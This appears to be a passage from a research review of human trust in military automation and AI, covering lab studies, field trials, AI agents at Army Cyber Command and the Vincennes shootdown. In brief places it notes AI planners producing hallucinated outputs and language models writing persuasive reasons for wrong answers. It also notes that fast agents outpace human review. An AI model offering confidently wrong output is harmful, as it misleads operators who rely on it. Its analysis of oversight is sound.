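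Horowitz and Kahn found that people with some background in AI were more likely to change an answer on its advice than people with the least or the most. They measured background with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. For familiarity alone, the figures were 19%, 29% and 22%. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and the best informed know when to check its advice.

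The curve is weaker evidence for automation bias than it looks, because it shows only how often people changed their answers. Someone who corrects a mistake on good advice counts the same as someone who abandons a right answer on bad advice. The far end of the curve also depends on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Background in AI explained very little of the variation in who changed their answers. A separate analysis of people who had done badly in the practice rounds gives more direct support. When they changed an answer on the AI's advice, the new answer was right about half the time for those with little background in AI and nearly 70% of the time for those with the most.

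People who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers on the AI's advice more than 25% of the time, while those who got all five right did so 18% of the time. This is sensible if the AI's advice is good, because people with poor judgement have more to gain from help. It also makes aversion to AI harder to measure because, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, a person who rejects correct advice may distrust the machine or may feel sure of their first answer.

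People also followed advisers more often when the researchers described them as extensively tested. This description made little difference to whether participants followed the AI if their general trust in AI was below the median. Those with more trust were substantially more likely to follow the AI when it was described as tested.

Kahn and colleagues found a stronger response to the same description among cadets and regard it as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That may be right in service, where an operator can learn something about a system from its test record. In the experiment, however, the researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was correct, regardless of how they had described the adviser. Following the "tested" adviser more often therefore could not, on average, have made cadets more accurate. For the operator of the classifier, "extensively tested" would be useful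 only if she also knew whether the tests had included smoke.

Both experiments measured only errors of commission, because participants could not revise an answer unless they had first received advice. Omission may be the greater danger with a machine that rarely fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen the classifier succeed 500 times in a row has little reason to look closely at the next label. Advisers that are wrong in half of the trials give people far more reason to stay alert, so laboratory experiments that use them may underestimate the problem.

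### What the machine is doing, why, and what it expects

One way to help people judge a machine is to show them more of how it works. Chen and colleagues divide what a display can show into three levels, which correspond roughly to Endsley's three levels of situational awareness. If an uncrewed boat sets off to inspect a suspicious vessel, its display could show:

1. What the machine is doing: the boat is going to the harbour entrance by the coastal route.
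2. Why: the direct route is shorter, but it crosses a shipping lane.
3. What it expects: the boat should arrive in 12 minutes, but fog makes that estimate uncertain.

The best-known test is reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016). Each participant played an operator in charge of several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For every mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan, and the participant gave the vehicles their orders. Everyone completed eight missions at each of three levels of agent transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent.

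Participants' performance, trust and ratings of the system's usability rose with transparency, while workload and response times did not increase. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which transparency improved performance and the calibration of trust but slowed people down and increased their workload.

The agent probably made the kind of mistakes that this type of display helps operators notice. An operator who knows that the commander wants the boat to stay hidden can easily see the conflict when the display explains that the agent chose a route for its speed. An explanation would help less if the boat's sensors were faulty, because the reasons displayed would be consistent with the false data.

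*Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two further studies, which also found that transparency could improve performance without adding to workload. Trust rose with transparency, but adding the agent's uncertainty to the display did not raise it further. This is reasonable, since information about uncertainty should sometimes make people doubt the agent.

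A recent experiment with military pilots suggests the opposite. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, asked 24 US Army aviators to handle four subtasks at once on a computer. An automatic system estimated each pilot's workload and could take over part of the work. The display showed the system's state and its reasons in some sessions but not in others. The researchers also varied whether the pilot chose to hand over a task or the system took it.

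Transparent displays gave the pilots extra information but increased their workload (*p* = .002), made them less efficient at multitasking, and left them less able to understand and anticipate the situation (*p* = .005). Transparency did not reliably change their trust (*p* = .098), which depended mainly on how tasks were handed over (*p* = .002). When handovers were voluntary, pilots relied on the automation more appropriately, spent less time watching tasks that it was already doing, and kept better track of what was going on.

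A voluntary handover with a plain display worked best, and a forced handover with a transparent display worked worst. Vogl and colleagues recommend plain displays by default, with explanations available on request or in selected phases of flight.

The difference from Mercado and colleagues' result may come from the tasks. Their participants had to choose between plans, and the agent's reasons were part of the information they needed. The aviators already had four jobs, and the reasons for a handover gave them more to read. If this explanation is right, a display should give reasons when a person has a decision to make and enough time to use them. Vogl and colleagues' pilots were professionals, but they were working on a standard laboratory task, so the size of the penalty in a real cockpit is uncertain.

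### Explanations and stated confidence from language models

A program that uses a language model can easily add a paragraph of reasons and an estimate of its own confidence to every output, which covers the second and third of Chen and colleagues' levels. But it can write equally fluent reasons for a wrong answer, so it matters whether explanations help people reject bad advice or only make them accept more of it.

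Lyons and colleagues describe a cautionary experiment with an older kind of software. When researchers showed people why a path planner recommended re-routing a drone, people complied twice as often, and the correlation between trust and compliance disappeared. The explanation apparently persuaded people who did not particularly trust the planner as well as those who did.

Whether doubling compliance is good depends on when people comply. Suppose the classifier's operator accepts 30% of its labels in both clear air and smoke, and a new explanation raises this to 60% in both. Her accuracy stays at 75%, so the explanation has not helped. If she had accepted labels only in clear air and the explanation persuaded her to accept them in smoke too, her accuracy would fall from 82.5% to 75%. Acceptance rises in both cases, so a developer who measured only acceptance would report success in both.

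Kahn and colleagues draw on a 2025 review of automation bias by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The review covers AI advice in general, but fluent text probably has the same problem, because reading a good argument can feel like checking it. An operator verifies the label "hostile" by looking at the vehicle through another sensor, not by reading the program's explanation for the label.

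Showing an aid's confidence has worked better, at least with older decision aids. McGuirl and Sarter found in 2006 that people calibrated their trust better when an aid kept updating its confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability. In the example, a label marked "60% sure" would give the operator a good reason to use her own judgment in the smoke. But if the program showed 90% confidence in both conditions, she would accept every label and be right only 75% of the time.

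A unit could check whether a language model's stated confidence is accurate before relying on it. It would count how many of the answers given with 90% confidence were right, separately for each condition in which soldiers will use the model. If about nine in ten were right in clear air but only six in ten in smoke, operators would have to ignore the stated confidence in smoke. The check does not show whether busy people will act on an accurate figure. Testing that requires an experiment in which operators receive some wrong answers among the right ones.

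### Trust after an error

Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more distrustful of an AI system after it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable. Attempts to restore trust after an error are called trust repair, and a machine might apologise, explain the error or promise to do better. Whether trust ought to return depends on what went wrong. For example, if a classifier mislabels a truck in smoke, an apology that restored the operator's general confidence could lead her to accept its labels in smoke again. It would be more useful to tell her that the classifier is unreliable in smoke but as good as before in clear air.

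Experienced operators may be able to distrust one unreliable machine without losing trust in the others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust within human-machine teams* describes a simulation in which fighter pilots each monitored four uncrewed aircraft. They had to report unusual behaviour and choose one of the four to strike a ground target. An unreliable aircraft did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others.

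The pilots' reaction makes sense if the faulty aircraft has a damaged sensor, but not if the fault is in software that all four aircraft share. To respond correctly, pilots need to be told which kind of fault it is or trained to work it out.

Experience with the drone crews also suggests that restoring trust is the wrong goal while a fault persists, since the crews whose trust stayed steady after calibration training were no better at correcting the pilot. A useful test of trust repair would give all crews the same apology but fix the fault for only half of them. A good repair message would lead crews to rely on the machine again only where the fault had been fixed.

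### Medics and decisions without a right answer

In all these cases, someone can eventually find out whether the machine was right, but some military decisions have no agreed answer, such as which of two equally injured people a medic should treat first. DARPA's In the Moment programme studies such decisions. Turek (2024), of DARPA, describes trust in this programme as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithmic system. The programme tests whether people are more willing to delegate to an AI system that shares their priorities.

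McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers first assessed how far each person took four considerations into account:

- whether a patient was to blame for the situation
- whether the patient belonged to the medic's own unit
- the medic's own safety
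- whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current ones

They then showed the participants triage decisions by systems that ran on language models, with similar priorities, with opposing ones, and with no adjustment.

Participants trusted an AI system more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was .22 when the systems matched people on one consideration and .23 when they matched on several, so similarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. When participants had to choose between the adjusted and unadjusted systems, those who delegated chose the adjusted system 85% of the time. Both results can hold because people may differ greatly in how much they trust any AI system and still agree on which of two they prefer. The forced choice also did not measure how many medics would prefer to delegate to neither.

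The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trials with DARPA's methods at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026) describes the procedure. Participants first worked through scenarios at a desk, which revealed their priorities, and then handled mass casualties in virtual reality. They also reviewed the decisions of a supposed lead medic, whose priorities either matched theirs or did not, and said whether they would delegate to that person. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI system. Dstl published its account in March 2026 without results, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that the analysis was still under way.

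Hiding the AI lets participants judge the decisions without being influenced by their general opinion of AI. But medics in service would know that they were delegating to a machine. The British design cannot show whether someone who accepts a stranger's priorities in virtual reality would refuse the same priorities from a program or accept them too easily.

Greater willingness to delegate might speed up treatment when there are more casualties than medics, as Dstl hopes, but it would not necessarily improve the treatment. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one patient before another. A medic who nonetheless favours casualties from his own unit may be most willing to delegate to a system with the same bias. The close match between medic and machine would then increase trust and make the bias harder to notice, because the machine's choices would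 not conflict with the medic's.

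## Field trials and daily use in the armed forces

Soldiers, pilots and staff officers have worked with real robot vehicles, aircraft and software outside the laboratory, some as part of their daily jobs. Few of these trials had a control group, so they show what happened in a unit more clearly than why. Much of the news about newer systems also comes from commanders, manufacturers and public affairs offices, who all have an interest in success, although Army researchers did publish poor ratings of a robot vehicle that their own service was developing.

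### How robot-vehicle crews talk

The US Army has tested armed robot vehicles whose crews sit in a second vehicle. One soldier drives the robot and another works its gun. The Army Research Laboratory records conversations within such crews to find out how well they cooperate.

Baker, Schaefer and Hill (2019), in *Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming*, argue that a crew's communication shows how its members gather, exchange and use information. They compare four ways to analyse it: sorting messages into categories by hand, analysing the words by computer, mapping who talks to whom, and measuring the voices themselves. They also introduce REFLECT, a program for logging each exchange while the crew works. Researchers can turn the log into a map of the crew, with thicker lines between the members who talk most.

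Baker made similar counts for two four-person teams, one of soldiers and one of Marines, by transcribing everything they said on a gunnery range at Fort Benning, Georgia. According to *Assessing Communications of Humans and Autonomous Systems*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, the soldiers performed better. Their commander and gunner accounted for almost half of the team's talk, and their commander and radar operator never spoke to each other. Among the Marines, the commander and gunner accounted for about 35%, and the other members shared the rest more evenly.

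This appears to contradict the drone-crew experiments, in which crews that volunteered more information did better. Baker attributes the difference to experience. The soldiers knew the gunnery tasks, while the Marines were still working them out and telling one another what they saw. But he had only one team of each kind, so it is unclear whether the soldiers' narrow communication pattern helped them or simply came with practice. It might also hurt them if a robot made a mistake that only the radar operator could see, since he and the commander did not usually talk to each other.

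*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, in which a platoon trained first in simulation and then on the vehicles. Four robot crews fired live ammunition in seven engagements each, and experienced evaluators scored them by the Army's ordinary gunnery standards. Two crews qualified in all seven engagements and a third in six. The fourth crew, the least experienced, qualified in three because it was slow to identify targets and to fire.

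The soldiers rated the robots poorly, however. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers gave them an average of 1.57 for trustworthiness and 1.43 for autonomous capability, while gunners gave them 3.5 and 2. Drivers also had the least trust in the cameras and other awareness aids, at 26 out of 100, compared with 51 for gunners. Despite substantial training, crews did many tasks by hand that the machine could have done.

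Brewer and colleagues attribute the low ratings to new and unfinished equipment that did not make clear what had gone wrong when it failed. The robots also had a speed limit in autonomous mode, for safety. Soldiers may therefore have been right to drive by hand, and their low trust may have been well calibrated. Checking this would have required a record of when the autonomous mode worked properly and whether the soldiers used it then. The gunnery scores do not settle the matter, because a crew that drives its robot by hand can score well without any teamwork from the machine.

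The gunners rated the autonomous driving as a problem although they never used it, and Brewer and colleagues suspect that they picked up the drivers' opinion. If so, a driver who has seen the robot fail ten times can save the gunner from having to learn this first-hand, but a driver who gave up on it after one bad morning can pass on that opinion too. The briefing after an exercise is a good time to ask each team member separately what they have personally seen the machine do.

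The laboratory also counted words in transcripts of four gunnery runs. Words of perception, such as "look", "heard" and "saw", made up 6–8% of the talk in most runs and about 4% in the lowest-scoring one, compared with about 2.7% in everyday language. The researchers think such words could be a sign of good teamwork and trust. With only four runs, this is just a suggestion, and poor performance may instead reduce the use of these words, since a crew that finds few targets has little to report seeing.

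An instructor could not yet use these methods during an exercise, because somebody usually has to transcribe the recording afterwards. Baker told AFCEA that speech recognition works best for one person speaking clearly in a quiet room, whereas a vehicle is noisy and its crew uses jargon and talks over each other. The laboratory planned to test its methods on data from field experiments, according to the U.S. Army's *Army, ASU publish human-autonomy communication tips*, but it also continued to use simulators. *Identifying New Team Trust and Team Cohesion Metrics* (Milner, Seong and colleagues, 2020) paired West Point cadets with a veteran commander in a driving simulation. The laboratory's 2023 slides, available on the robotics website Robotistry, illustrate three of the methods with a seven-person crew, also in a simulation.

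### F-16 pilots and the system that takes the controls

A fighter pilot who is disoriented or unconscious can fly a working aircraft into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16s compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It has one narrow job, so by the stricter criteria it is automation and not a team member. But it overrides the pilot in an emergency, and researchers have tracked pilots' trust in it for years.

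The Air Force had been developing the system since at least 1983, and pilots fiercely resisted it even though it could save their lives. Air Force slides from 2017, which appear in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), contrast that early resistance with four confirmed "saves". They attribute the change to extensive interviews and surveys of pilots, the system's visibility, design features such as transparency, and repeated redesign.

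Pilots trust an automatic collision avoidance system less when it activates needlessly. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), which draws on the views of test pilots, covers the "nuisance budget", in effect an allowance for how often the system may step in when the pilot did not need it. Engineers can reduce needless activations by making the system wait longer, but the aircraft then has less height in which to recover. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues also studied the test pilots, and considered the culture and organisation around them as well as the technology. For example, a pilot might resent a system that works as intended if the squadron treats an activation as an embarrassment.

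A pilot may fly his whole career without needing the system, but he will remember any time it pulled up when he had the ground in sight. The best evidence in its favour comes from other pilots' near-crashes, so publicity about saves matters. The first F-16 the system was credited with saving was flying in Syria. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that the researchers hoped for more such stories and also wanted to remove whatever undermines the calibration of trust. Good news alone can only raise trust, so to calibrate it, pilots also need to hear about needless activations in other squadrons and about any situation the system was not built to handle.

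Saves are unusually strong field evidence because the aircraft's path before the system activated shows where it was heading, so no control group is needed. No such record exists for the opposite case, in which a pilot distracted by a needless activation loses a fight or makes another mistake. The number of saves is therefore better evidence for keeping the system switched on than for judging the full drawbacks of doing so.

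Wang (2025) and six co-authors studied trust over a longer period, reviewing more than 200 hours of test flights made between 2021 and 2023 with an optionally piloted aircraft, which can fly with or without a pilot in control. They describe how changes in the underlying factors altered people's trust, the level of trust they required, and their behaviour. They interpret the flights using three existing models of trust, so the study illustrates the models but does not test them against each other. The analysis covers normal operations, so it does not show how trust would have changed after a serious autonomy failure.

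### Uncrewed wingmen

In DARPA's air combat programme, where researchers measured pilots' trust, the software flew the pilot's own aircraft, whereas a drone wingman is a separate aircraft that the pilot may not be able to see. The US Air Force calls such drones Collaborative Combat Aircraft and has ordered two designs, Anduril's FQ-44 Fury and General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance, whose prototypes carry the prefix YFQ. It wants the first in service around the end of the decade and 500 by 2032.

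Tests of how people give them orders began with a stand-in, General Atomics' older MQ-20 drone, and moved on to the Fury.

| Date | Who gave the orders | How | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | F-22 pilot | Tablet in the cockpit | MQ-20 |
| February 2026 | F-22 pilot | Dedicated pilot interface, with autonomy software on the F-22 | MQ-20 |
| April 2026 | Airmen on the ground | Rugged laptop | YFQ-44A |
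| Early October 2026 | F-22 pilot | High-level tactical directives | One YFQ-44A |

Tablets are cheap and easy to install, but the pilot has to look down and touch a small screen while flying a jet. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* notes that a vice president of General Atomics, which sells the drone, has admitted that this is hard when the pilot also has weapons to operate. In the February test, the pilot used the new interface to adjust the drone's waypoints and to order manoeuvres, combat air patrols and simulated attacks.

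The Aviationist's *YFQ-44 CCA Begins Testing with U.S. Air Force Experimental Operations Unit* (2026) reports that airmen used the April laptop to load mission plans, start taxiing and take-off, give the aircraft tasks in flight and collect its data afterwards. In the summer, fighters flew beside both new drones without controlling them. According to the Air Force announcement reported in D'Urso's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026), an F-22 pilot then acted as a "quarterback" and the drone's software carried out his directives.

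The quarterback image fits one way of dividing the work. In American football, the quarterback calls a play by name and the other players already know their parts. "Patrol here" could be such a play. If the pilot moves waypoints, she knows where the drone is going because she chose the route. If she calls a play, she sends one message instead of ten, but she has to predict the route the software will choose and needs to know quickly whether it has identified the right area. A fixed set of plays makes this easier because pilots can practise each one until they know what to expect, but it is less useful in situations the plays don't cover.

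Voice control would leave the pilot's hands and eyes free. But the drone's software would have to handle the same noise, jargon and overlapping speech that cause automatic transcription to fail in an armoured vehicle, and a misheard order would move an armed aircraft. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that the debate has so far centred on touchscreens. He also reports that Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned in December 2026 that connecting all the sensors could overwhelm pilots with data. Cropsey wants the decisions left to the pilot to be largely intuitive. His warning carries some weight because he helps to run the office that buys the aircraft.

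The number of drones per pilot is undecided, with past proposals ranging from three to eight. If each drone needed one decision every two minutes, a pilot with three would face a decision every 40 seconds, and a pilot with eight every 15 seconds, while also flying and fighting. The October flight involved a single drone, so it cannot show how many would overload a pilot.

One faulty drone can take up a disproportionate share of a pilot's attention. In the fighter pilot simulation that PsyPost described, the unreliable drone caused significantly more workload than the other three. Pilots who trusted a drone more reported less workload from it, but this may only be because they checked it less. Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, said the study needs repeating.

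The Air Force created the Experimental Operations Unit to work out how to use the drones. Its airmen write the first tactics and procedures as they fly the prototypes, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise*. The U.S. Air Force's official release *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes the April sorties as a move towards running operator-led experiments earlier.

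In July 2026 the unit took its Furies to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Much of the practice was on the ground, where airmen refuelled the aircraft, loaded them with dummy missiles and launched them again, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The drones also flew alongside crewed aircraft in simulated scenarios. A larger exercise, Emerald Flag, was to follow (Trevithick, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, 2026).

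This way of learning resembles Wood's proposal for handlers, because the same people see the machine's early faults during its development. Squadron pilots who receive the finished aircraft will not have that experience. If they are taught only the procedures, they will know what to do but will not have seen what happens when the drone behaves unexpectedly. Cropsey wants trial and error to happen in simulation first, which could give later pilots some of this experience if the simulated drones are allowed to fail as the real ones did.

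The Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center collected data at Creech. Its judgement should be more independent than the unit's own, though the centre belongs to the same service. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* quotes the centre's commander as saying that such data can inform fielding decisions much earlier than usual. Press accounts of the exercise list tasks the unit completed but give no figures on workload or on orders that the drones misunderstood. They are good evidence that airmen can service and launch the aircraft. The public still does not know how well a pilot and a drone coordinate when a plan goes wrong.

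### Machine plans at Nellis

Headquarters staffs work more slowly than cockpit crews and have more people to check each other, but Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that the Air Force will still need new doctrine, training and permissions before leaders and operators are comfortable with software agents. The Air Force's best-known test is a series of experiments in 2025, in which a battle management centre at Nellis Air Force Base had operators work with software developers in short sprints.

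In the third sprint, seven teams of developers, six of them from industry, worked with American, British and Canadian operators. The software had to produce courses of action, or possible ways to carry out a commander's intent. For example, a course of action for a bomber strike has to specify the route, the tankers and the jamming of enemy radar. Henley reports the results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, written for the Air Force's public affairs office. Machines produced recommendations in under a minute, and 97% of those from the best system were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the same standard.

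An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence website, adds two qualifications missing from the official release. The 97% came from a single vendor, which had cleaned up the spreadsheets, put the data into a common format and translated the narrative material before running its software on the problem. The sprint also lasted only two weeks. On a real staff, somebody has to prepare the data, often with half of it missing, and a fair timing would include that work.

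The comparison is also uneven because it sets the best of several machines against typical human performance. Comparing the average machine with the average planner, or the best with the best, would be more informative. Adding a third group of planners who use the software and check its plans would be even more useful, since that is how the Air Force means to use it.

Even with a 97% success rate, staff still need to check the plans. If an officer receives ten options and each has an independent 3% chance of being unworkable, about one set in four will contain at least one bad plan. Because most sets contain no bad plans, she may stop checking. Viable plans may also need more work. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, began as a sceptic and came to trust the software as a starting point, but she described some of its plans as roughly 80% solutions. Her assessment of its usefulness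 to her is fairly well calibrated, though it is one officer's view in an official release.

The software did less well in an earlier sprint. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, reported that software from two vendors was only about as accurate as people, although each vendor's software produced more than 6,000 solutions for some 20 problems in an hour. In one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. An officer would need 100 hours to spend one minute on each of one vendor's 6,000 solutions, so in practice another program has to choose which ones she sees, and her judgement then depends on that program too.

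The title of TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* indicates that the earlier results also included hallucinations, or invented outputs. Organisers of the third sprint monitored the software and saw none. The result would have been firmer if they had planted a few false entries in the data and counted how many the operators caught. The simulation could not fully include bad weather, so the organisers added it by hand, for example by closing an airfield, and the software never had to plan around a live weather forecast.

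### Agent Network and smaller staffs

The Pentagon has since begun a much larger project. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* dates its launch to 25 June 2026 and lists the regional commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America as partners. The agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, while people still decide on targets. *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports a promise of rigorous testing and operational evaluation. The launch announcement describes intentions, so it does not show how staffs work with the agents.

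The War on the Rocks essay argues that such agents should let headquarters shrink, since a smaller staff is easier to hide and move. It recommends cutting people who produce information and keeping those with the experience to challenge it. The essay also warns that officers may defer to polished plans they did not build, and that a staff that always plans with machines may be unable to plan without them when the network fails. An enemy could exploit officers' deference without hacking anything, by showing the sensors decoy formations.

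A captain who can spot the hidden assumption in a fuel estimate usually learned how by compiling such estimates as a lieutenant. If a staff cuts the people who produce information and gives their work to agents, it may run out of experienced critics ten years later, long after a trial has ended.

The essay proposes a pilot headquarters to test a smaller staff. To isolate the effect, the Pentagon would also need a second headquarters of ordinary size in the same exercise, and it should cut both off from the network for a day. The three commands in Agent Network could also provide a comparison. If they received the agents some months apart, those still waiting could be compared with those already using them.

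### Agents with a job at Army Cyber Command

Army Cyber Command, which operates and defends the Army's networks, has gone furthest in treating AI agents as staff members. It set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build these agents. Each one fills a work role that a person in the cyber force also holds, such as data engineer or host analyst. The task force has eight to ten people, and SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command* reports that it took about 45 days to train agents to reproduce human workflows. Seventeen groups of agents scan the Defense Department's network every day.

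The command treats an AI agent much like a new analyst. An agent must pass the same job qualification as a person before it receives a mission, according to TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*. If it makes a mistake, people correct it and send it back for more training. Each team of agents checks in daily with its human team, which reviews its work. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October 2026 that the agents would gain independence step by step. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may do without supervision. As of that month, people still checked all of the agents' work, and no agent could accept operational risk on its own.

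Giving an agent a familiar role helps its human colleagues, who already know what a host analyst should deliver and whom to ask when something is missing. Having the agent pass the same qualification as humans is less reassuring, because the test leaves out much that an examiner can assume of a human analyst, such as that she will stop and ask if an order makes no sense. An agent may answer every question correctly and still fail to do this. The test for agents should therefore include items that would seem too basic for a human candidate, such as an instruction that contradicts itself.

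The daily check-in is the command's main safeguard, but the agents work so fast that their output is hard to review. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, according to Ceder of *Military Times*. At that rate, an agent does about three months of an officer's work between check-ins, so people can look at a sample but cannot redo the work. A daily meeting also suits regular reports better than surprises, because an agent that misreads its task in the morning can act on the mistake until the next day unless it raises the alarm or a person notices. Drone crews found it hard to notice problems when the pilot's messages looked normal.

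Eubank's figure, which he gave at an Army conference, comes with no description of the task or how the result was checked. On the same panel, the Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, said that fear should not keep the service from fully embracing the technology. Commanders under such pressure may give an agent more authority because it is fast. To show that supervision still works, the command could publish how many errors people found at the check-ins, how many came to light later, and whether the proportion changed as agents gained independence.

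### Everyday use

Most military AI agents do ordinary work. Pentagon staff have built more than 100,000 of them with simple tools on unclassified networks. *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents* (Williams) reports an average of 25,000 sessions a day. At least three-quarters of the agents therefore go unused on a typical day, so the total mainly reflects how easy they are to make.

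The usual claim is that AI agents save time. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November 2026 that an agent had cut a cyber task in the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. His team built it in a tent at Fort Campbell, beside the soldiers who did the work, and then asked those soldiers to spread its use. His account, in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, does not mention the time spent finding and correcting the agent's errors. Soldiers who help build an agent may also know its weaknesses better than the units that later receive it from them.

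The same article describes a chatbot that tells Army recruiters which waiver an applicant needs and how to process it. An Army specialist sees it as a benefit that recruiters make fewer demands on their senior colleagues. But a station commander who answers such questions also learns which rules his recruiters misunderstand and which applicants are likely to cause trouble. If recruiters ask the chatbot instead, he has to find this out another way, such as by asking them.

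## Accident investigations

Military units seldom publish their everyday mistakes with machines, but after a disaster they usually have to explain what happened. Inquiries reconstructed in detail how the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and how American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003. The highly automated weapon systems involved would not meet the stricter definitions of a team member, but their crews had to decide within minutes whether to believe what they saw on a screen or heard from a colleague. On the *Vincennes*, crew members gave incorrect reports even though the system's data were correct, while the Patriot crews acted on incorrect information from their system.

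### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. The ship's Aegis system, which links radar tracking to its missiles, detected the airliner at once. Seven minutes later, two missiles hit the airliner 8 nautical miles from the ship. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reports that about 290 people were on board.

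The crew's first mistake was to misidentify the aircraft. An aircraft's transponder answers radar queries with a code. The airliner sent the code that the control tower had assigned, and Aegis recorded no other. But the sailor in charge of identification also had a separate readout of replies from a patch of sky he had selected. The patch did not move with the aircraft, and he left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds after take-off. The readout then showed a reply that probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there. The crew associated that code with Iranian F-14 fighters, so he announced an F-14, and a colleague labelled the aircraft an F-14 on the command team's large screen.

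The second mistake concerned altitude. The captain, Rogers, received correct altitude reports until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on data about aircraft, began to report that it was descending, although the ship's recordings show a steady climb.

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude | Altitude given by the crew |
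|---|---|---|
| 29 | 7,000 ft | 7,000 ft, in a radio warning |
| 20 | About 10,000 ft | 10,000 ft, in a radio warning |
| 15 | About 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft, as the coordinator remembered it; 7,700 ft, as an air controller remembered it |
| 10 | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft, as a radar operator remembered it |
| 8 (missiles hit) | 13,500 ft | 7,000 ft, as the missile supervisor remembered it |

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, his mind may have rejected data that did not fit. They arrived after the formal hearing had closed and made this judgement in hindsight.

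Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator passed on only distances, which others took for altitudes, or confused the two numbers on his display. This fits some of the numbers. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, described reports of a fall of 1,000 feet per mile, which is what a listener would hear if he took "twelve, eleven, ten" miles for thousands of feet. At 12 miles the airliner was at about 12,400 feet. But this does not explain why several people remembered figures near 7,800 feet. The cause matters for training, because standard phrases such as "range twelve miles, altitude twelve thousand, climbing" would prevent a mix-up of numbers, whereas correcting a fixed belief requires a second person to check the display.

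### How the report travelled

The coordinator spoke on an internal voice circuit meant for a few senior positions, but other operators had joined it and it was hard to be heard. He repeated his warning in every gap, and towards the end he was reportedly yelling. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats could have seen on the console directly in front of him that the aircraft was climbing. Instead he told Rogers as fact that it was descending, and later testified that he "had no reason to doubt" the men who reported it.

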